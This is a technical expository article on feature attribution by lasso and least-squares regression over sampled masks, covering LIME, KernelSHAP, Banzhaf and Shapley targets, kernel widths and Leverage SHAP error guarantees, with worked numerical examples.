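# Feature attribution by lasso and least-squares regression on sampled model evaluations

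## How regression turns model evaluations into attributions

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it moved the output. In one family of methods, the user runs the model many times on versions of the input with some parts removed, records each output, and fits a linear function to the results. The function's coefficients are the attributions. This procedure needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works equally for a decision forest, an image classifier or a language model behind a paid interface.

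The two best-known instances are LIME and KernelSHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which gives more weight to evaluations close to the original input and reports a short list of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which keeps the regression but changes the weights so that the coefficients approach Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Both are popular, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, split the procedure into modules that users can swap individually. They treated LIME as one possible combination of these modules and considered it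 a mistake to equate LIME with the whole approach, as people often do.

### The procedure

The first step is to divide the input into features, which are units that one can switch on or off. The right unit depends on the data and on what a reader of the explanation can understand. In a table, it is usually a column. Ribeiro and colleagues divided texts into words and images into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing a language model's answer back to the text in its prompt, mostly used sentences. For an input with d features, a mask z is a vector of d zeros and ones, with 1 for each feature that is kept and 0 for each one that is removed.

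Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the features a mask removes have to be replaced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three standard options. The first inserts a fixed reference value, such as gray pixels or a column's mean. The second draws the missing values from background data, regardless of the features that stay, and averages the model's outputs. The third averages only over values that are plausible given the features that stay, which is harder because it requires estimating a conditional distribution. The two kinds of average give the same result only if the features are independent. For text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the removed sentences, while *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), which describes a system for tracing answers back through long conversations, leaves the text in place and blocks the model's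 attention to it, so that the passage being explained keeps its position.

The choice of model output also matters. For a classifier, it is typically the probability of one class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert the probability p of the model's answer into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear function can take values outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Together, the replacement rule and the output assign a number to every mask z, and this assignment is the value function v(z). In *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 explanation methods share this structure. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine and how they summarize the results, for example with a linear fit.

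LIME for tables fills in removed values with fresh random draws, so the same mask can produce different outputs. Sokol and colleagues identified this step as a source of the unstable explanations that earlier users had reported without finding the cause.

There are 2^d possible masks, and one evaluates the model on a sample of m of them, where m is the budget. Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw uniformly from all masks, which amounts to flipping a fair coin for each sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of features first and then the features themselves, so nearly empty and nearly full masks appear much more often than under uniform sampling. The user normally fixes the sampling scheme before seeing any output. According to *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of Shapley estimators evaluate the model first and estimate afterwards, although the paper's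 own method chooses new masks based on earlier results.

What remains is the fit. The surrogate is a simple function that stands in for v, here the linear one

b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_d z_d,

with coefficients chosen to bring it close to the recorded outputs. The coefficient bⱼ is the amount by which the surrogate rises when feature j goes from removed to present, and the user reads it off as the attribution of feature j.

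### A case with four features and six masks

Take a prompt of four sentences, and let v be the log-odds of the model's answer. To have something to check the fit against, suppose that the value function is

v(z) = −1 + 2z₁ + 0.5z₃ + 1.2z₁z₃.

Sentence 1 matters most and sentence 3 matters less. The two reinforce each other, and sentences 2 and 4 do nothing. The person running the fit knows none of this and sees only the outputs for six masks:

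| Mask | Constant | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Response v(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The columns z₁ to z₄ form the design matrix, with m = 6 rows and d = 4 columns. The column of ones goes with the intercept b₀. Three standard ways of choosing the coefficients differ only in what they add to the squared error:

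- Least squares: minimize Σᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − b₀ − zᵢ·b)²
- Ridge: minimize Σᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − b₀ − zᵢ·b)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²
- Lasso: minimize Σᵢ wᵢ (vᵢ − b₀ − zᵢ·b)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here i runs over the m masks and j over the d features, vᵢ is the output for mask zᵢ, and zᵢ·b is the sum of the coefficients of the features that the mask keeps. The weights wᵢ say how much each mask counts. LIME's weights fall with distance from the full input; KernelSHAP's depend only on how many features the mask keeps. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty, which leaves the intercept alone. With all weights equal to 1, the fits come out as follows:

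| Fit | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, six masks | 2.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Ridge, six masks, λ = 2 | 1.20 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Lasso, six masks, λ = 2 | 2.13 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Least squares, all 16 masks | 2.60 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

Least squares gives sentence 4 a coefficient of 0.60, although that sentence has no effect on the model. This happens because the model contains the product 1.2z₁z₃, which no sum of single-sentence effects can reproduce. The best additive fit to all 16 masks is 0.3 too high for half of them and 0.3 too low for the other half, so the errors balance out. Over six masks they do not, and the regression assigns some of the imbalance to sentences 2 and 4. The part of v that no additive function can express is the non-additive remainder. The regression treats it as noise, but it isn't random, so a second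 run on the same masks would give the same outputs and the same wrong coefficients.

Ridge shrinks all the coefficients toward zero but makes none of them exactly zero. The lasso does set some to exactly zero, because its penalty grows by the same amount per unit of coefficient, however small the coefficient is, and a feature that improves the fit by less than that amount per unit is left out. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of features that belong in the fit, which is why sentence 3 drops to 0.35. LIME avoids this shrinkage by using the lasso only to select features and then refitting the selected ones by least squares. In the example, a refit on sentences 1 and 3 alone gives 2.80 and 1.10, closer to the bottom row than any other estimate so far from the six masks. The result depends on λ, and at any value below 1.6 the lasso also selects sentence 4.

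### Why the fit is convex

However irregular the model may be, its outputs are fixed numbers by the time the fitting starts. The squared error is then a bowl-shaped function of the coefficients. The ridge and lasso penalties are convex too, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Such a problem has no false minima: if no small change to the coefficients lowers the total, no large change does either. (The bowl can still have a flat floor, where many coefficient vectors do equally well.)

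Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to cap the number of nonzero coefficients in LIME at a fixed K. That constraint is not convex and makes the exact problem intractable, so they used lasso to select features as an approximation.

In feature attribution, a "convex surrogate" replaces the model, and "convex" describes the problem of fitting the surrogate. In classification theory, the same phrase means a loss function, such as the logistic loss, that replaces the count of misclassified examples, because that count changes in jumps and is hard to minimize.

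### Recovery, sparsity and too few evaluations

The bottom row of the second table is the target attribution, the coefficients that the same weighted regression would return if fitted without a penalty to the model's evaluations on all 2^d masks. Recovery means approximating these coefficients from m masks. For KernelSHAP, the target is the vector of Shapley values, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) states that the sampled regression returns these values in the limit as m approaches 2^d.

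A fit that picks the right features can still be further from the target than one that doesn't. Of the two fits above, only the lasso leaves out the two idle sentences, but its sum of squared differences from the target is larger (0.78, against 0.49 for least squares). Even a surrogate that recovers the target well describes the model poorly if v is far from additive, because the target itself is then a poor summary.

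A coefficient vector is k-sparse if only k of its entries are nonzero, and approximately sparse if the other entries are small. The target in the example is 2-sparse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for sparsity in real prompts by removing one sentence at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the statement under study by a factor of at least two. In news summarization and question answering, few sentences were relevant by this measure, even when the context was long. This is decent evidence of sparsity in such tasks, but if two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone may change the probability very little, and then neither counts as relevant.

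Sparsity becomes important when there are fewer independent evaluations than the surrogate's d + 1 unknowns (counting the intercept), because the problem is then underdetermined. Suppose only the first four masks in the example had been evaluated. The coefficients (1.5, 0, 0, 1.7) with intercept −0.5 match all four outputs exactly, and so do (3.2, 0, 1.7, 0) with intercept −2.2. The first vector gives weight to sentence 4 but not sentence 3, and the second does the reverse. Both are 2-sparse, so a general preference for few features does not help choose between them. A lasso with a very small penalty would return the first vector, which has the smaller sum of absolute values but is wrong about both sentences 3 and 4. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies KernelSHAP to bank forecasts, warns that a penalty may stabilize an underdetermined fit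 and still change how the credit is divided.

The word "independent" matters in that definition. Three masks and their complements give six rows, but these can't determine five unknowns. Each mask and its complement add up to the same row, with a 2 for the intercept and ones elsewhere, so at most four of the six rows are independent.

### How many evaluations one can afford

The time needed to compute an attribution is roughly the number of masks times the time needed to compute one value of v. If v averages over 100 background rows, each mask takes 100 runs of the model. A table with 30 columns has about a billion masks, and evaluating them all at a tenth of a second each would take more than three years. Evaluating a few thousand masks is usually practical, and that is far more than d. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree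 random forest from 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for one prediction of Inception, an image-classification network.

When prompts are short, masks can far outnumber sentences. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences get 1,000 masks each. Longer prompts can have more sentences than masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32, 64, 128 or 256 masks, and one of their examples fits weights for 98 sentences from 32 masks. Across their five data sets, the average context ran from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles, and the longest had 872. These are not long prompts by present standards, since they kept only contexts that fit into a window of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

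*Focus-LIME* (2026) states that the number of samples must grow with the number of features for the regression to be stable, while the price of querying a large language model limits how many samples a user can afford. This growth is unavoidable for plain least squares, which needs at least d + 1 masks to determine its coefficients for d features. Removing one feature at a time instead of fitting a regression helps little, since that still takes d evaluations. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, consider even this likely to be intractable for long prompts when the features are tokens.

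Tang and colleagues reached this limit when they applied ContextCite to conversations. Conversations in one of their two collections had a median of 77 sentences, more than the 64 evaluations used to fit the lasso, so they called the fit "underdetermined by construction". Each evaluation also required a pass through the whole conversation, whereas attention-based attribution needs only one pass. Their system repeats the attribution at every step back through the earlier turns.

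## What the coefficients estimate

As the number of masks grows, the least-squares coefficients converge to the target attribution. This target depends on the value function v, the probability of sampling each mask, and the weight the regression gives that mask. In the limit, only the product of the probability and the weight matters, because drawing a mask twice as often has the same effect as doubling its weight. Different choices can therefore produce different feature rankings for the same prediction of the same model, even without sampling error.

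Take four features and the value function

v(z) = 3.5z₁ + 12z₂z₃z₄.

Feature 1 adds 3.5 whatever else is present. Features 2, 3 and 4 add 12 together, and nothing unless all three are there. Three common targets come out as follows:

| Target | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform masks, equal weights (Banzhaf values) | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12.5 |
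| Shapley kernel with sum constraint (Shapley values) | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15.5 |
| Very narrow LIME kernel (leave-one-out) | 3.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 39.5 |

Feature 1 ranks first in the top row and last in the other two, although the rows differ only in how the masks are treated. If v were additive, all the rows would agree, because an additive function would fit v perfectly under any weights. Banzhaf and Shapley values differ only when three or more features interact, because both split a product of two features evenly between them.

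### Uniform masks and Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value of feature j is the average change in v when j joins a set of other features, with all 2^(d−1) such sets counted equally. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that least squares over all masks, equally weighted, returns these values. The proof subtracts 1/2 from every entry of the design matrix, so that a kept feature has the entry +1/2 and a removed one −1/2. Over the full set of masks, any two columns agree in exactly half the rows, so their products cancel and the columns are orthogonal. Least squares then fits each feature separately, and bⱼ is the mean of v over the masks that keep j minus its mean over the masks that remove j. Pairing the masks that differ only in j shows that this difference is the Banzhaf value.

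In the example, feature 2 changes the output by 12 when features 3 and 4 are both present, and otherwise has no effect. Both are present in a quarter of the sets, so feature 2's average effect is 12/4 = 3. ContextCite includes each sentence independently with probability 1/2, so apart from the lasso's shrinkage, its coefficients estimate Banzhaf values of the log-odds.

If the sampling keeps each feature independently with probability q instead of 1/2, a feature's coefficient becomes the average change in v from adding that feature when each of the others is present with probability q. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) develops this weighted form of the Banzhaf value. With this sampling, features 2 to 4 each get a coefficient of 12q², which is 0.75 at q = 1/4 and 9.72 at q = 0.9.

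### The Shapley kernel and the sum constraint

Shapley values use a different average. The Shapley value of feature j is the mean change in v when j is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. In any one order the changes add up to v(all) − v(none), so the Shapley values do too. In the example, the last of features 2, 3 and 4 to be added contributes the 12. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4.

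KernelSHAP gets the same numbers from a regression. A mask that keeps s of the d features has the weight

w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With four features, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for masks that keep one, two and three. The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the full mask, and these infinite weights amount to two exact constraints:

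b₀ = v(none) and b₁ + b₂ + … + b_d = v(all) − v(none).

Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. Charnes and colleagues had already characterized Shapley values as the solution to a constrained least-squares problem in 1988. Lundberg and Lee noticed the parallel while preparing their paper and applied the result to model explanations. Their proof has gaps, which van Batenburg set out to fill in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam.

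One can see why the equivalence holds by comparing two coefficients at a time. Take any weights that depend only on s. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to each coefficient satisfies an equation, and subtracting the equation for feature j from the one for feature i leaves

bᵢ − bⱼ = weighted average over T of [v(T and i) − v(T and j)].

Here T runs over all sets of the other d − 2 features, and a set with t features is weighted in proportion to w(t + 1). The sum constraint adds the same term to both equations, so it cancels. Under the Shapley kernel, each T's share of the total weight is t!(d − t − 2)!/(d − 1)!, so all sizes of T have the same total share. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same average. The difference between any two regression coefficients therefore equals the difference between the corresponding Shapley values.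 The constraint also makes the two sets of values have the same sum, so each coefficient equals its Shapley value.

For features 2 and 1 in the example, T can be empty (share 1/3), {3} or {4} (1/6 each) or {3, 4} (1/3). Adding feature 2 to T instead of feature 1 changes v by −3.5 in the first three cases and by 12 − 3.5 = 8.5 in the last. The average weighted by these shares is 0.5, so feature 2's coefficient is 0.5 larger than feature 1's. The coefficients of features 3 and 4 are also 0.5 larger than feature 1's. All four must sum to 15.5, so the coefficients of features 1 to 4 are 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.

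A fit written by hand needs both the Shapley kernel and the sum constraint to give Shapley values. Weighting the masks of one to three features by the kernel, but with a free intercept and no sum constraint, gives (2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The differences between features are correct, but every value is 1.5 too low. Imposing the sum constraint on uniform masks instead raises all the Banzhaf values by 0.75, to (4.25, 3.75, 3.75, 3.75), and feature 1 still ranks first.

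### LIME's kernel width

For images and text, LIME takes the distance between a mask and the full input to be D = 1 − √(s/d) and gives the mask the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, place this scheme alongside the others by writing every target as a matrix product Av. The vector v lists the outputs for all 2^d masks, and the matrix A, with one row per feature, depends only on the method. For weighted least squares with an intercept,

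A = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW without its first row,

where Z is the table of all masks with a column of ones in front and W holds the weights. The matrix never involves the model. It follows that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions, and that one can compare two methods by comparing their matrices, before running any model.

As ν grows, all the weights approach 1, and with uniform masks the target approaches the Banzhaf values. As ν shrinks toward zero, the full mask outweighs the masks that lack one feature, which outweigh all the rest. Lin and colleagues argue that the target then approaches leave-one-out, the drop in v from removing one feature from the complete input. They confirmed this numerically but did not prove it, though a proof is short. The full mask and the d masks that lack one feature give d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, and the leave-one-out solution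 fits them exactly. It has errors only on the other masks, whose relative weight vanishes, so any other solution has a larger weighted error once ν is small enough.

Between the two limits, the coefficients have no simple interpretation. With uniform masks and the default width for images, ν = 0.25, the example gives 3.76 for feature 1 and 5.44 for each of the others. At ν = 0.1 it gives 3.21 and 10.95. Feature 1 changes the output by exactly 3.5 in every context, but its coefficient is not 3.5 in either fit. The kernel correlates the features across the weighted masks, so feature 1's coefficient includes part of the curvature that the other three cause.

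Lin and colleagues computed the matrices for 10 to 25 features and found LIME's target almost equal to the Banzhaf values at all default widths. This makes sense for images, because nearly all uniform masks keep about half the features, and the kernel hardly varies over that narrow range of sizes. With only four features the range is wide, which explains the 5.44. The finding is less certain for text and tables, because their calculation includes the kernel but not how LIME samples. For text, they also use the package's nominal width of 25 but leave out its scaling. The package multiplies distances by 100, so its effective width is 0.25.

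### What LIME's coefficients mean for tables, images and text

Tabular LIME cuts each column into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. A "kept" feature is one whose sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, published the first theoretical analysis of the method. They assumed a linear model f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b and normally distributed samples with mean μ and variance σ², and they measured distance between the actual values, where the package compares masks. With no penalty, they derived the average coefficients in closed form. Their formula amounts to

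bⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of xⱼ inside the input's bin − mean of xⱼ outside it),

where both means refer to the weighted samples. Along each column, these samples follow a normal distribution centered at (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ)/(ν² + σ²), a point between the overall mean μⱼ and the input's value ξⱼ.

Each coefficient is thus proportional to the model's partial derivative, and is zero for features the model ignores. But the factor in parentheses differs between features, so one can't compare the sizes of their coefficients. For f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ in ten dimensions, with ν = 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, though both features have slopes of the same size. At ν = 0.53 the second coefficient was zero. This happens when the center of the weighted samples coincides with the middle of the bin, because the mean of x₂ is then the same inside and outside the bin, and so is the mean of f.

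The surrogate was also wrong at the input it was meant to explain. When all features are "kept", it predicts the model's output at the average point of the input's bins, which generally differs from the input. The error therefore stays above zero no matter how many samples one draws, unless the contributions of different features cancel.

In a second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed the package's default weights, which depend only on how many features have left their bins. Sampling keeps each feature in its bin with probability 1/4, independently of the others, and these weights preserve the independence. Their formula for the coefficients then reduces to the weighted Banzhaf value with

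q = 1 / (1 + 3·exp(−1/(2ν²))).

A very narrow kernel gives q = 1, which is leave-one-out, and a very wide one gives q = 1/4. At the default width as they state it, √(0.75d), a table with ten columns has q ≈ 0.26. The default target for tables therefore lies well away from the ordinary Banzhaf value, on the far side from leave-one-out, and in the running example features 2 to 4 would get less than 1 each. (Published analyses disagree about this default, so it is safer to read the width off the installed package.)

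For a linear model, the coefficients no longer depend on the kernel width ν, so changing ν can't make them vanish. If the model has interactions, a coefficient can still vanish at some widths. For v = −z₁ + 3z₁z₂, the coefficient of feature 1 is −1 + 3q, which is negative for wide kernels, zero at ν ≈ 1.11 and positive for narrower ones. Garreau and von Luxburg also warn of artifacts with decision trees. The explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation even if a tree's split separates them.

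LIME for images is the simplest case, because it switches each superpixel with a fair coin. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the wide-kernel limit

bⱼ = 2 × (mean of v when superpixel j is kept − overall mean of v),

which is the Banzhaf value in another form. They tested the theory on a detector that outputs 1 if all pixels of a given shape are lit. When the shape spread over p superpixels, each received about 1/2^(p−1), the same rule that gives 12/4 = 3 in the running example. For smooth models, they found experimentally that LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel (this method averages the model's gradient along a path from a reference image to the input). Their formula also exposes a weakness of the default replacement, the superpixel's mean color. Where a patch is nearly uniform, replacing it changes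 almost nothing, and its coefficient can be close to zero even if the patch is important.

LIME for text first draws the number of words to remove, uniformly from 1 to d, so its coefficients do not approach Banzhaf values even when the kernel is very wide. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies models whose inputs are TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. If the model is linear in these scores, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's model coefficient and its score. The factor exceeds 1 because each shortened document's scores are rescaled to unit length, which raises the scores of the remaining words. In one of the paper's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no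 principled way to choose the width.

The more features act jointly, the further these targets drift apart. Suppose the output rises by 1 only if all p features of a group are present. The table shows what each member of the group receives:

| Target | General formula | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for tables, wide kernel | 1/4^(p−1) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.000004 |
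| Banzhaf; LIME for images, wide kernel | 1/2^(p−1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| LIME for long texts, wide kernel | 6/((p+1)(p+2)) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Shapley | 1/p | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for text follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's result for products of word indicators when the document is long.

### Choosing a target

*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) proves that every attribution rule that is linear in v is the solution of some least-squares problem with linear constraints, so being the solution of a regression is no reason to prefer one target over another. The choice has to depend on the question that the attribution is meant to answer.

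Leave-one-out directly measures how removing a single feature changes a given output. It needs no regression, but it handles redundant features poorly. If each of three sentences is enough on its own to produce the model's answer, each gets a leave-one-out score of zero, whereas each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

Shapley values suit a user who wants to divide up the whole difference between v(all) and v(none), for instance to report how much each column contributed to a credit score. Lundberg and Lee argue for them on the grounds that the attributions add up to this difference and are consistent. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. They claimed that, once absent features get zero, no other additive attribution has both properties. Van Batenburg gives a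 counterexample and shows that one must also require symmetry, which means equal credit for features with equal effects. Few people would want to give up symmetry, so the practical case for Shapley values stays much the same. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that with several background rows the result is the average of the Shapley values for each row, so what the attributions add up to depends on the choice of background rows.

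Banzhaf values suit the question of which features matter when many others may be missing, and they give the best additive prediction of v for a random mask. Liu and colleagues consider them more intuitive than Shapley values because they treat every set of features as equally important, and cite evidence that they are more robust. Lin and colleagues' results support the claim about robustness. Among rules that treat features symmetrically and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest effect, the Banzhaf value is the least sensitive to changes in v, as measured by the norm of A. If every output shifts by at most ε, the vector of Banzhaf values moves by at most 2ε for any number of features, whereas the vector of leave-one-out values can move by 2√d·ε. Among rules whose attributions must add up to v(all) − v(none), the Shapley value is the least sensitive by the same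 norm.

Banzhaf values have two drawbacks: they don't add up to anything in particular, and they describe the model on inputs with about half their content missing. With 100 features, about 96% of all masks keep between 40 and 60 of them, and a half-deleted document may be nothing like the inputs the model receives in use. Keeping each feature with probability 0.9 is better suited to studying modest deletions from the real input, and the coefficients can still be interpreted as average effects.

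LIME's exponential kernel is meant to provide the same locality, but for images and text it is hard to recommend as a way to define what the coefficients should estimate. A coefficient can fall outside the range of the feature's actual effects, as the 3.76 for feature 1 does, and its sign can depend on the kernel width, which nobody knows how to set. A user who wants a local explanation does better to choose the inclusion probability explicitly and weight the masks equally.

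## Least squares with more evaluations than features

Few users can evaluate all 2^d masks, so in practice the regression that defines Shapley values runs on a sample. If the model is additive, sampling costs no accuracy, because least squares returns the exact values as soon as the masks determine all the coefficients. With any other model, some of the non-additive remainder leaks into the coefficients. How much leaks in depends on the number of masks and on how one draws them. (Budgets below d leave the fit underdetermined, which is a different problem.)

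### Removing the sum constraint

KernelSHAP draws m masks with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel w(s) and minimizes

Σᵢ (v(zᵢ) − v(none) − zᵢ·b)², subject to b₁ + … + b_d = Δ,

where Δ = v(all) − v(none). The kernel is missing from the sum because the sampling already supplies it. Weighting the errors by the kernel as well would count it twice and change the target. A user who draws masks with some other probability p(z) has to multiply each squared error by w(s)/p(z) to keep the same target.

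Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, turned this into an ordinary regression by first giving every feature an equal share of Δ. Write bⱼ = Δ/d + cⱼ, so that the departures cⱼ from the equal share sum to zero. For a mask that keeps s features, the response and the row of the design matrix become

y(z) = v(z) − v(none) − sΔ/d, and x(z) = z with s/d subtracted from every entry.

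One then minimizes the weighted sum of (y(z) − x(z)·c)² with no constraint on c. Each row x(z) sums to zero, so adding the same number to every cⱼ leaves the fit unchanged. The minimum-norm solution has entries that sum to zero, and adding Δ/d to each entry gives the attributions.

In the earlier example v(z) = 3.5z₁ + 12z₂z₃z₄, the total is 15.5 and the equal share is 3.875. The mask that keeps only feature 1 has the row (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and the response −0.375. Fitting all the masks gives c = (−0.375, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and adding the equal share to each entry gives the Shapley values (3.5, 4, 4, 4).

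### Conditioning and leverage scores

In most regressions, correlated columns make some combinations of coefficients much harder to estimate than others. The full Shapley regression has no such weak spots. To see why, take any c whose entries sum to zero and add up w(s)(z·c)² over all masks. Each square cᵢ² appears with the total weight of the masks that keep i, and each product cᵢcⱼ with the total weight of the masks that keep both i and j. By symmetry, the first total is the same for all features and the second for all pairs. Because the entries sum to zero, the products over all i ≠ j add up to −Σcⱼ². What remains is Σcⱼ² times the difference between the two totals, which is the weight of the masks that keep i but not j. Each size s contributes exactly 1/d to that weight, and there are d − 1 sizes, so

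Σ_z w(s)(x(z)·c)² = ((d − 1)/d) · Σⱼ cⱼ².

An error of a given size in the attributions therefore raises the objective by the same amount, whichever features it affects. Statisticians call such a design perfectly conditioned.

This identity also shows which masks matter most to the fit. The leverage score of a row is the largest share of the total sum of squares that the row can account for, over all choices of coefficients. A row with a score near 1 carries information that the other rows lack. Here the maximum occurs when c is proportional to x(z) itself, which gives

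leverage of z = w(s) · [s(d − s)/d] · [d/(d − 1)] = 1/C(d, s).

The leverage scores of all masks of a given size add up to 1, so sampling in proportion to leverage means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then a random mask of that size. The Shapley value also counts all sizes equally.

KernelSHAP draws mask size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), which favors nearly empty and nearly full masks. With 100 features, about 20% of its masks keep or drop exactly one feature, compared with 2% under leverage sampling, and 8% keep between 40 and 60 features, compared with 21%.

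### The Leverage SHAP guarantee

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, is the Shapley regression with masks drawn by leverage score. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted coefficients bring the objective over all masks, including those never evaluated, within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum, provided that m is of order

d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ).

For a fixed failure probability δ, this is d·log d + d/ε. The first term is roughly the number of masks needed for the sampled design to resemble the full one closely enough that no combination of coefficients goes almost unmeasured. The second term comes from the remainder, which is uncorrelated with every column of the design over all masks but keeps some correlation over a sample. Reducing that correlation to the required level takes about d/ε masks. This term also grows as 1/δ, so the proof requires many masks to guarantee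 very high confidence.

This growth rate is close to the best possible for a linear regression in which each response takes a lot of computation. More complex sampling methods avoid the logarithm, but Musco and Witter knew of no efficient way to apply them to a table with 2^d rows.

A guarantee about the objective is only useful if it carries over to the attributions, and here perfect conditioning helps. The amount by which a fit exceeds the minimum of the objective is exactly (d − 1)/d times the sum of squared errors in its attributions. Let R be that minimum, which is the kernel-weighted sum of squares of the non-additive remainder, and compare it with the additive signal:

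γ = R / [((d − 1)/d) · Σⱼ cⱼ²].

With φⱼ for the true Shapley values and b̂ⱼ for the estimates, Musco and Witter obtained

Σⱼ (b̂ⱼ − φⱼ)² ≤ ε·γ·Σⱼ φⱼ².

A large γ makes the attributions less accurate because the regression treats the remainder as noise, and more noise per unit of signal takes more masks to average out. Experiments on value functions of 10 to 16 features, built with chosen values of γ, checked that γ isn't just a by-product of the proof. The error of every regression method tried rose with γ while the objective stayed equally close to its minimum, so a fit can nearly minimize its objective and still give poor attributions.

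For the four-sentence prompt used earlier, with one product of two features, γ is about 0.16. For 3.5z₁ + 12z₂z₃z₄, it is 640. The second value looks worse than it is because the denominator includes only departures from the equal share, and these four Shapley values are almost equal. Musco and Witter's proof gives a sharper bound, with Σcⱼ² in place of Σφⱼ², which limits the squared error in the second example to 120ε instead of about 38,600ε.

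Computing γ takes all 2^d evaluations, so a user can't compute it for a large problem. Musco and Witter measured it for boosted trees on four small data sets with 4 to 12 features. The medians ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and on each data set at least three quarters of the inputs had a γ below 1. These values are reassuring, but the trees had depth four, so no single tree could combine more than four features.

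No method can guarantee that every attribution is right to within a constant factor using far fewer than 2^d evaluations. If v is zero on all masks except possibly one, a method has to evaluate that mask to determine whether any Shapley value is nonzero, and finding it can take about 2^d evaluations.

### A guarantee for KernelSHAP itself

KernelSHAP was eight years old when Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved the first error bound for it at a finite number of masks. Their framework covers two ways of using a sample. One is sketched regression, which solves the least-squares problem on the sampled rows, as KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP do. The other relies on perfect conditioning. Since no combination of coefficients needs special treatment, the full solution is simply a weighted sum over all masks,

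c = (d/(d − 1)) · Σ_z w(s) · y(z) · x(z),

and one can estimate this sum by averaging over the sample, without solving any equations. This second estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated samples.

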